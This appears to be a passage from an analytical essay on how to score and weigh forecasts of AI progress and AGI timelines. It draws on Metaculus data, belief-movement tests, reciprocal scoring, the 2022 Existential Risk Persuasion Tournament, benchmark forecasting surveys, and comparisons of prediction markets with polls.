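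The Metaculus question on weakly general AI can be scored provisionally in this way. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 19 April 2027. A straight line between those points gives about 41% by late October 2026, when the question was still open. If a rival had given 10% for the same period and started with the same weight as the crowd, the rival would then have held only about 60% of the weight, against the crowd's 40%. Even this gain could be reversed, because under Metaculus's published rules, the arrival date is when a system that judges later accept was first publicly described. A ruling in 2027 could therefore place the arrival in 2026.

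### Leaving room for "never"

Some milestones may never arrive, because of a war, a ban, or a definition that no real system fits. A distribution that reaches 100% by some date rules this out, so its log score penalty grows without limit if the milestone does not arrive. The CRPS breaks down when a forecaster gives "never" any probability. With even 1% on "never", the penalty grows by 0.01² every year after arrival, without end, so the total is infinite. A cut-off date, even a distant one, solves this. Metaculus uses the year 2200, and members put 1.5% of their probability beyond it in the copy that Metaculus showed in July 2025.

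A forecaster who gives some probability to "never" must raise it as years pass without the event. Suppose she gives "never" 10% and spreads the other 90% over future dates, with half of what remains falling in each successive decade. If the event hasn't happened after twenty years, 22.5% is left for later dates and 10% for "never", so the probability of "never" should now be 10/32.5, or 31%. If she still says 10%, she has either seen evidence that the event is more likely or failed to update. Somebody who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date, so any survey that asks for one will misreport that person's view or leave it out.

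### Checking how a forecast moves

Scoring forecasts while a milestone has not yet arrived yields evidence slowly, so researchers have looked for other evidence of a forecaster's quality. They can score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. They can also examine how a forecast changes over time, which requires no outcome.

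*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something. It defines the movement of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

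For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

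Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test almost exactly, once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. (The events were different and a market price combines many people's views, so this doesn't show that having money at stake cured the problem.)

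The test can detect a fault that a calibration check misses. Someone who bases each forecast only on the latest news may be perfectly calibrated, yet will swing back and forth without ever becoming surer. But the test can't detect a bad starting point. In simulations where people updated correctly from the wrong initial probability, it flagged them about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged people with no fault. This is a serious limit for AI timelines, because much of the disagreement is about starting points. The test also needs a lot of data. It caught moderate overreaction 10% of the time with ten series of forecasts and 62% of the time with a hundred.

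Copies of the question on weakly general AI show how far the Metaculus crowd has moved.

| Copy | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

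Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median moved sixteen months later, and by October it had moved most of the way back. The medians alone can't establish that the crowd was updating erratically. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from somebody who is updating correctly, if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. The same difficulty applies to medians. Sixteen months is a bigger shift for a crowd that is sure of the date to within a year than for one that is unsure by decades. The quartiles narrowed, though, so the crowd became more certain even as its median moved.

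The test works better on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027. Linear interpolation between the published dates gives a probability of about 56% in August 2025 and 54% in October 2026. In July 2026 it must have been below 50%, since the median was later than 2027. If it was 40%, the total movement was roughly 0.045, with no fall in uncertainty to justify it. That is far too little to show that the crowd updated incorrectly. For a single forecast that starts near 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's published bound requires a movement of about 2.7, equivalent to about 120 swings of 15 points, before a reader can reject correct updating with 95% confidence.

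The headline median moved later, but the crowd may have become more confident that the milestone was close. In August 2025, the crowd put about 36% of its probability before late July 2026. If it had then learned only that the milestone hadn't arrived by that date, its median should have moved to roughly the middle of 2029. The median that Metaculus showed in July 2026 was almost a year earlier than that, and the one in October was about two years earlier than the same calculation gives for that month. Forecasts that members had never updated would also have held the median early, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

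A reader also can't fault a single forecaster for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so a correct forecast barely moves for months. If the only relevant news were AGI's arrival, a forecast that it won't arrive by 2030 would behave in much the same way, and a stubborn forecaster and a careful one could produce the same record.

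Overreaction may be the more common problem when news comes in small pieces. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about the date of AGI. If the same pattern holds for AI forecasts, a reader could reasonably give less weight to this month's change in a forecast and more to the forecast's average over several months.

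### Paying people to predict other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward good answers to questions that nobody can settle in time. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate groups, and pays each one according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. If forecasters all expect one another to work hard and look for the truth, each one's best guess at the other group's median is their own best estimate of the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning the answer people converge on when they can't coordinate.

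Forecasters rewarded for matching each other may converge on something other than their best estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, with a prize if all three answers match. They would win if they all did serious modelling and arrived at 500 million, but also if they all said zero. The method therefore depends on who is in the group. If one person is known to do the modelling regardless, the others have to match a careful answer, and saying zero no longer works.

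The researchers tested it on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group knew that nobody would score them. Another competed for $100 prizes based on the real outcomes. A third competed for the same prizes but was scored on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters also took part, with prizes for accuracy. The table shows each group's typical error relative to the average of the unscored group, so a more negative number is better.

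| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Being scored against the panel worked as well as being scored against reality for central forecasts, but slightly worse across the whole distribution (p = 0.03). The second result matters more for AI timelines, where the disagreement is often about the tails.

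The experiment was also an easier test of the method than an AI timeline would be. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, points out that participants had to predict what a panel of proven experts would say, which is closer to an older technique called proxy scoring than to two groups predicting each other. That panel was good at the experiment's questions, but nobody has shown that any panel is good at dating AGI, and superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 pandemic policies would affect deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, so the study shows how to run the method but doesn't test its accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend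 the method for long-range questions and argue that even modest gains over the next one to five years would be worthwhile.

The main objection is that the method rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 but expects the other group's median to be 15%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 15%. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care about both the truth and the prize. If she cares equally about the two, her best report is 37.5%, halfway between. The model avoids the problem by assuming everyone's information is unbiased, so that each person expects the group to agree with them. But people with unusual views on AI timelines usually know their views are unusual, so they don't expect the group to agree.

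Private information causes the same problem. Karger and colleagues respond that in a large group, someone else will probably find the same facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering something, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This argument works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. An employee who knew about that result would earn more by ignoring it.

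Reciprocal scores could still encourage a panel to do careful research, which is mostly what the experiment tested. They are less useful for deciding which panel members to trust. The highest scores go to whoever was closest to the other group's median, so weights based on those scores would pull the combined forecast towards that median, which the reader could have used directly.

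## What a track record shows, and how much of one is needed

A track record on AI has to come from questions that resolve soon, such as those about next year's benchmark scores. It may be too short to separate skill from luck, and people who are good at forecasting next year may be no better than others at forecasting 2040.

### Building the record

For a track record to be usable, the organiser must fix the list of questions and the rules for settling each one before anyone answers. Every forecaster answers the whole list within the same few days. The organiser keeps the dated answers and later scores all of them, including the poor ones.

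In a fast-moving field, a forecast's accuracy depends heavily on when it was made. The website AI Digest was collecting forecasts for 2025 when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median from after it was about 10% above. Comparing the accuracy of early and late respondents would therefore mostly show who had seen the news.

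Questions can also lose their meaning. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasive abilities, but OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework, and the question resolved without an answer. Organisers need a rule for such cases in advance, or forecasters will argue for cancelling whichever questions went badly for them.

A commentator who makes fifty predictions in passing and later links only to the six that came true has no track record. Selection can also be less obvious. Epoch AI mentions that two well-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, finished 3rd and 14th of the survey's 421 participants. That suggests skill carries over from earlier work, but it's weak evidence if nobody reports how other well-known forecasters did. A better test would be to list everyone with a strong earlier record before the survey closes,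 and then report where each of them placed.

Comparing people only on the questions they share works for two people, but it discards a lot of data when hundreds of forecasters each answered different questions. A statistician can instead treat each score as the sum of one number for the question's difficulty and one for the person's skill, and find the numbers that best fit all the scores. The skill numbers are then comparable, provided that people didn't choose questions they knew an unusual amount about.

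### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose two people have answered the same questions, and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.03 on average. Across single questions, the gap has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.25. It would vary that much if their forecasts were always 25 percentage points apart on questions equally likely to resolve yes or no.

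Luck moves the average gap over *n* independent questions by a typical amount of 0.25/√n, which statisticians call its standard error. By convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before anyone rules out luck. This requires

0.03 = 2 × 0.25/√n, so n = (0.50/0.03)² ≈ 280

If the true gap is 0.03, the measured gap over 280 questions will fall short of the threshold for a clear result about half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing it, the two forecasters would have to answer about 560 questions.

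| Independent questions | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.088 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.056 | 70% |
| 38 | 0.041 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 88% |
| 280 | 0.015 | 98% |

Organisers who can easily generate questions do work at this scale. In ForecastBench, an ongoing contest, the Forecasting Research Institute scores AI systems and people. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system appears on the preliminary leaderboard only after at least 225 of its forecasts about published data series have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Nobody can write 225 questions about AGI that have uncertain answers and resolve in ten days.

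### Questions that come out together

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so that luck on one makes luck on another no more likely. AI questions usually aren't. In a year of fast progress, someone who expected fast progress will do well on mathematics, coding and company revenue all at once. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two questions' score gaps, then *n* questions carry as much information as

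n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, which sounds negligible, 38 questions count as 38/4.7, or about eight. A hundred count as nine, and no number of them ever counts as more than ten. For questions about similar benchmarks the correlation may be far higher. At 0.6, four questions count as 1.4.

An organiser can lower the correlation between questions by mixing in other subjects, but then the record contains less about AI. The AI questions all depend on whether AI as a whole is moving faster or slower than expected, which is what a reader of timelines most wants a forecaster to judge well. One year provides roughly one test of that judgement, however many questions the organiser asks. Ten years of modest surveys would therefore be more informative than one enormous survey.

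### Why twenty questions can help a crowd

These numbers seem to conflict with a well-known result from the Good Judgment Project, a four-year study of crowd forecasting in which hundreds of people forecast geopolitical events. The research arm of the American intelligence agencies funded the study. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the project, writes that a record of about twenty questions was enough to improve the crowd's combined forecast by giving better forecasters more influence.

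The two results are consistent because improving a crowd's average is much easier than ranking two people. After twenty independent questions, a reader trying to pick the better of the two forecasters in the table will be wrong 30% of the time. In a crowd of several hundred, such mistakes partly cancel out.

Suppose true skill varies across the crowd with a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck adds variation to one person's score on one question with a standard deviation of about 0.18 (or 0.25 for the gap between two people). After twenty questions, the better-scoring half of the crowd will include many people who were merely lucky, but its average true skill will still be better than the other half's by about 0.029. Sorting the crowd perfectly by skill would give a difference of 0.048, so twenty questions provide about 60% of the possible gain.

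Based on the same numbers, a forecaster who beat the crowd's average by 0.05 over twenty questions should expect to beat it by only about 0.018 on the next twenty, because most of that lead was luck.

Atanasov also found signs of skill besides past scores. Accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and in small steps, and the project used update frequency to predict who would do best on a question. People who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. Readers of AI timelines therefore shouldn't put much weight on forecasters' ratings of their own expertise.

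Identifying the single best forecaster in a large field takes far more evidence than twenty questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the 527 forecasters, including AI systems, that ForecastBench had tested by August. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, so they could match its score by copying it. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. None beat it by more than luck could explain in a field of that size, though one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close.

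In a larger field, luck has more chances to produce a winner. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about twelve would still beat it by at least two standard errors. Keeping the risk of even one false winner down to 5% means raising the threshold to about 3.7 standard errors, which would take about 950 independent questions with the gap and variation used above. Many people publish AI timelines, so whoever turns out to have named the right year will also have been picked from a large field.

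### The 2022 tournament and its first 38 answers

The best-known attempt to compare short-run accuracy with long-run views is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and it published the scores.

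The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall but were far apart on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
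| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of 65 to 1 in favour of trusting the experts on AI. But all four reflected the same surprise at how quickly AI improved. If they count as only 1.4 independent questions, the odds fall to about 4 to 1.

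Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the two climate technologies that the institute describes in detail. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

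Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists could produce this pattern without any special insight into AI if they generally expect their own field to move quickly, and the four AI outcomes alone can't rule that out.

Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

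The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Using that median would have improved accuracy over five times as much as knowing in advance which group would score best.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence is weak, and they didn't beat the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A high score on such questions may only show that a forecaster expects little to change. On the AI questions, assuming no change would have missed both the gold medal and the rise in all three benchmark scores.

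### What the missing correlation can show

The institute then sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so this comparison gives readers no reason to favor higher or lower estimates.

The institute found that accurate forecasters disagree about long-run risk in much the same way as inaccurate ones do, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would have left the combined estimate roughly where it was. This isn't evidence that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because testing that would require the long-run outcomes, which nobody has.

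The sample was large enough to rule out a strong link between risk estimates and accuracy, but not a moderate one. If all 169 people answered both kinds of question, a result near zero excludes correlations stronger than about 0.15 between risk estimates and *measured* accuracy. The correlation with true skill could be stronger, because luck affects the scores. Under the assumptions used above for the crowd, a measured correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.35 if the 38 questions count as eight independent ones, or about 0.2 if all 38 are independent. Even then, the link would be of little use to anyone choosing weights today, because at a measured correlation of 0.15 the risk estimates of the most accurate quarter would differ from the average participant's by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

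Who joined the tournament and who stayed could also hide a link, or create one. The superforecasters had all proved their accuracy beforehand, so their skill varied less and any correlation with it would be harder to detect. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

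The result's largest limitation for AI timelines is that it concerns risk estimates rather than dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks people will control it easily will give a low risk of extinction, and so will someone who doesn't expect AGI this century. Accuracy could therefore be strongly related to people's dates even if it is unrelated to their risk estimates.

The tournament did include questions on dates, and some will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. The institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will directly test whether skill lasts over longer horizons. Until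 then, the transfer of skill to long-horizon questions "remains an open problem", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts it.

Researchers have also compared long-run views with skill at predicting other people's answers, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards. In the 2022 tournament, the people best at this gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computers that have their own experiences, found little connection between such scores and people's beliefs. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

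On the timing questions, respondents who were better at predicting their peers' answers expected the number of digital minds to grow faster once the first ones existed, and the link was stronger for larger populations. The survey warns that skill at predicting colleagues may reveal little about whether one's own views are right.

### Records on AI questions

Researchers had begun to score AI forecasts before the tournament. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. The first year's results fell far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. Steinhardt admitted in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he had underestimated progress too, and he registered his own forecasts for the second year.

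*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by mid-2023, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved after their first miss, but superforecasters had not and still underestimated AI progress.

This contest and the 2022 tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU, and their forecasts covered overlapping years, so the superforecasters' second failure adds much less evidence than an independent one would. The researchers' improvement is more informative, because it shows that one group learned from a bad result within a year.

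AI Digest's survey for 2025 was broader and had very different participants, whom the website recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. The table shows their median forecasts, the outcomes by the end of 2025, and how many of their 80% intervals (ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer) contained the outcome.

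| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
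| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the share of intervals that held may refer to the older figure.)

The intervals contained the outcome 77% of the time on average. This apparently excellent calibration is based on only seven tests, even though the table covers roughly 900 intervals, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome.

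The revenue forecasts were the most clearly wrong. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the error came mostly from expecting too little growth.

The median forecaster did less well on the yes-or-no questions. Three of the questions about OpenAI's danger ratings resolved, and in each case OpenAI raised the rating. The median probabilities of a raise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

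Epoch AI also compared people with short timelines to people with long ones, a comparison missing from the 2022 tournament. On the five benchmarks, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

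Two things limit what a reader can conclude from this tie. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so they might have come out ahead if progress that year had been slightly faster. The dispute about AGI also may not be about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who argues that AGI is decades away. A central disagreement between them is how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. They could make identical benchmark forecasts for years, and so earn identical forecasting scores, while still disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive.

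The survey's questions about the wider world are more relevant to that dispute, but there were only a few, and the results were mixed. Revenue grew faster than even these optimistic respondents expected, while public concern grew more slowly. A 2026 edition of the survey will add a second year of answers.

*AI 2027* also has a track record, though its authors and their colleagues did the grading. They estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, a milestone the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months. They deserve credit for publishing a grade that showed they had been too fast. But a speed ratio isn't a proper score, and nobody can calculate a Brier or logarithmic score for the scenario because it tells one story without giving a probability for each step. The graders also have to choose which claims to count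 and how to convert each one into a speed. An outsider could check those choices by listing every dated claim in the scenario before looking up any outcomes.

The early part of the scenario is also easier to get right. The scenario's distinctive prediction is that AI will speed up its own development once it takes over AI research. Good grades for the years before then mostly show that the authors extended existing trends well, which one of the simple algorithms in the 2022 tournament also did.

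The Forecasting Research Institute has been building a longer record since the summer of 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) judged that recent benchmark results already showed the median expert substantially underestimating progress. But opinions within each group differed widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the difficult programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030. The institute wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and learn what they believe about other topics.

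The panel's eighth wave, in 2026, is a closer test of timeline forecasts than the 2022 tournament was. The institute asked the same people to forecast when AGI will arrive and, in the near term, how long a task AI will be able to complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Once the near-term outcomes are known, the institute can check whether the panelists with early AGI dates or those with late ones forecast them more accurately. A single measure of AI progress is only one data point, so a gap between the two groups will not mean much until the panel has answered such questions for several years.

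## Are staked forecasts more accurate than unstaked ones?

Forecasters have short track records on AI, so a reader may prefer to trust those who have put money on their views. Whether that is wise depends on whether people forecast better by trading than by stating a probability, and on whether they forecast better with real money at risk than with play money or nothing. These questions are easy to confuse, but they are separate because a market can run on play money and an organiser can pay cash for accurate questionnaire answers.

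### Trading compared with stating a probability

The best evidence on trading comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran geopolitical prediction markets alongside prediction polls. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and receive Brier scores, and a formula combines their answers. This section gives the project's results on the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2.

Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues published the first large comparison in 2017, in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and collected forecasts of 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, while poll members, who worked alone or in teams, competed on Brier scores. In both seasons the market price was more accurate than a simple average of the poll's forecasts. But the team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers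 favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good past scores, and recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions.

The traders and the poll members were different people, and some of the poll members could talk to their teammates, so the result can't show whether stated probabilities contain information that trades miss. In the project's third year, its researchers ran another experiment in which the same people made trades and stated probabilities. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market that required them to state a probability with each order. The volunteers placed about 46,000 orders on 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average.

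| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest fifth of stated beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good past scores | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |

The plain average of stated beliefs did worse than the price, as in the 2017 experiment. Dropping old answers removed much of the gap, and weighting people by past scores more than closed it. The researchers had chosen the settings using earlier seasons, not these questions. With all the processing, stated beliefs scored 7% better than the price, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. Luck could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.15).

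Averaging the price with the processed beliefs gave a significantly better forecast than the price alone (p = 0.004), and a better one on 85% of the questions. Part of this improvement is automatic. Because the Brier penalty is a square, the penalty for the average of two forecasts is never higher than the average of their penalties, which here was about 0.219. The averaged forecast was therefore certain to beat the price's 0.227. The more informative result is that the processed beliefs were about as accurate as the price but often differed from it, so each could correct some of the other's errors.

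The orders also didn't fully reflect what the traders believed. Order prices and stated probabilities had a correlation of only 0.66, and 16% of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated probability was right. This happened more often when traders reversed a position (28%) than when they opened one (13%). Some traders were probably accepting a poor price to lock in a gain, in which case the price didn't show the probability they believed.

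Everyone in this experiment could see the current market price when stating a belief, so they might have done worse without seeing it.

### Choosing people matters more than choosing a system

In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of the system and of the people using it, using 136 questions from the project's final season. The superforecasters had all finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season.

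| | Market price | Team poll, combined by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Selecting the forecasters cut the score by about a fifth in both the market and the poll. Moving from a market to a poll cut it by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010, which the researchers call a tie. The data fit anything from polls being better by 0.035 to markets being better by 0.005, so they leave little room for a real advantage from trading. However, the superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems. Of the 107 who had been superforecasters the season before, 85 chose to stay in the poll, and people may do better in a system they like.

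A simple average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, ahead of the fully processed poll of ordinary forecasters. Even two of the ten superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, averaged 0.176. The superforecasters' whole advantage was in resolution, meaning they were better at telling which events would happen. They were no better calibrated than the larger crowd.

The market in the 2017 experiment was less accurate than team polls and the one in the 2024 study matched them, largely because the two markets worked differently. In 2017, traders posted offers and had to wait for somebody to accept them. The later market used an automated dealer, designed by Robin Hanson, that always quotes a price. In the project's third season, the researchers randomly assigned about 670 people to each kind of market and gave them the same 147 questions. The market with the dealer scored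 0.211 and the other 0.245 (p = 0.024). The difference was most visible on questions with few traders.

Hanson's dealer also makes trading more similar to stating a probability than it first appears. The dealer raises the price as people buy. With the project's settings, buying 100 shares in a new market moved the price from $50 to $59.87, at an average cost of about $55. Each share paid $100 if the event happened, so the buyer stood to make roughly $4,500, which is

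25,000 × (ln 0.5987 − ln 0.50)

If the answer is "yes", the buyer's profit is the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old price, multiplied by a constant. If the answer is "no", the same formula gives the buyer's loss, using the probabilities of "no" instead of "yes". Each trader is therefore scored as a forecaster against the previous trader.

Earnings were a noisier measure of skill than Brier scores. Among ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same system, rank in one season correlated with rank in the next at 0.38 in the polls but only 0.20 in the markets. A single large bet can give a trader a very good or very bad season. However, forecasters who had reached the top 2% through trading did as well as those who had reached it through ordinary polls when both groups later worked in the same poll.

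### What these traders had at stake

None of these experiments tested whether staking money makes forecasts more accurate. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money, and anyone who forecast at least 25 questions received a gift card, usually for $250, regardless of accuracy. Traders and poll members were both competing for a place on the leaderboard and an invitation to become superforecasters. Both groups had their reputations at stake, so the experiments compared two ways of collecting their forecasts.

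Karger and colleagues' experiment on reciprocal scoring comes closer to a randomized test of rewards. People competing for accuracy prizes made smaller errors than people who weren't scored. But the prize group received both a score and a chance to win money, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, and nobody in it could lose anything by being wrong.

### Real money compared with play money

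*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites that offered the same contracts on 208 professional American football games in autumn 2003. On TradeSports, people bet their own money, and trades averaged $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave newcomers a small sum of play money, and about 100 people traded on each game. The researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

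Both sites had a Brier score of 0.219, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an average logarithmic score of −0.631. The researchers also entered the sites' prices in a public forecasting contest, and the economist Siemroth reports that the prices came 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000 entrants.

One good forecasting method can't beat another by much on football games, though. A forecast of 50% for every game would have scored 0.25, only 0.031 worse than either site. The study's standard error for the gap between the sites was 0.016, about half of that improvement. This standard error treats the two sites' prices as unrelated, but they usually agreed, so the true uncertainty was smaller. A regression in the study gave the two prices almost exactly equal weights of about 0.5, but the weights had standard errors above 0.7, so the regression could not have detected even a large difference in accuracy.

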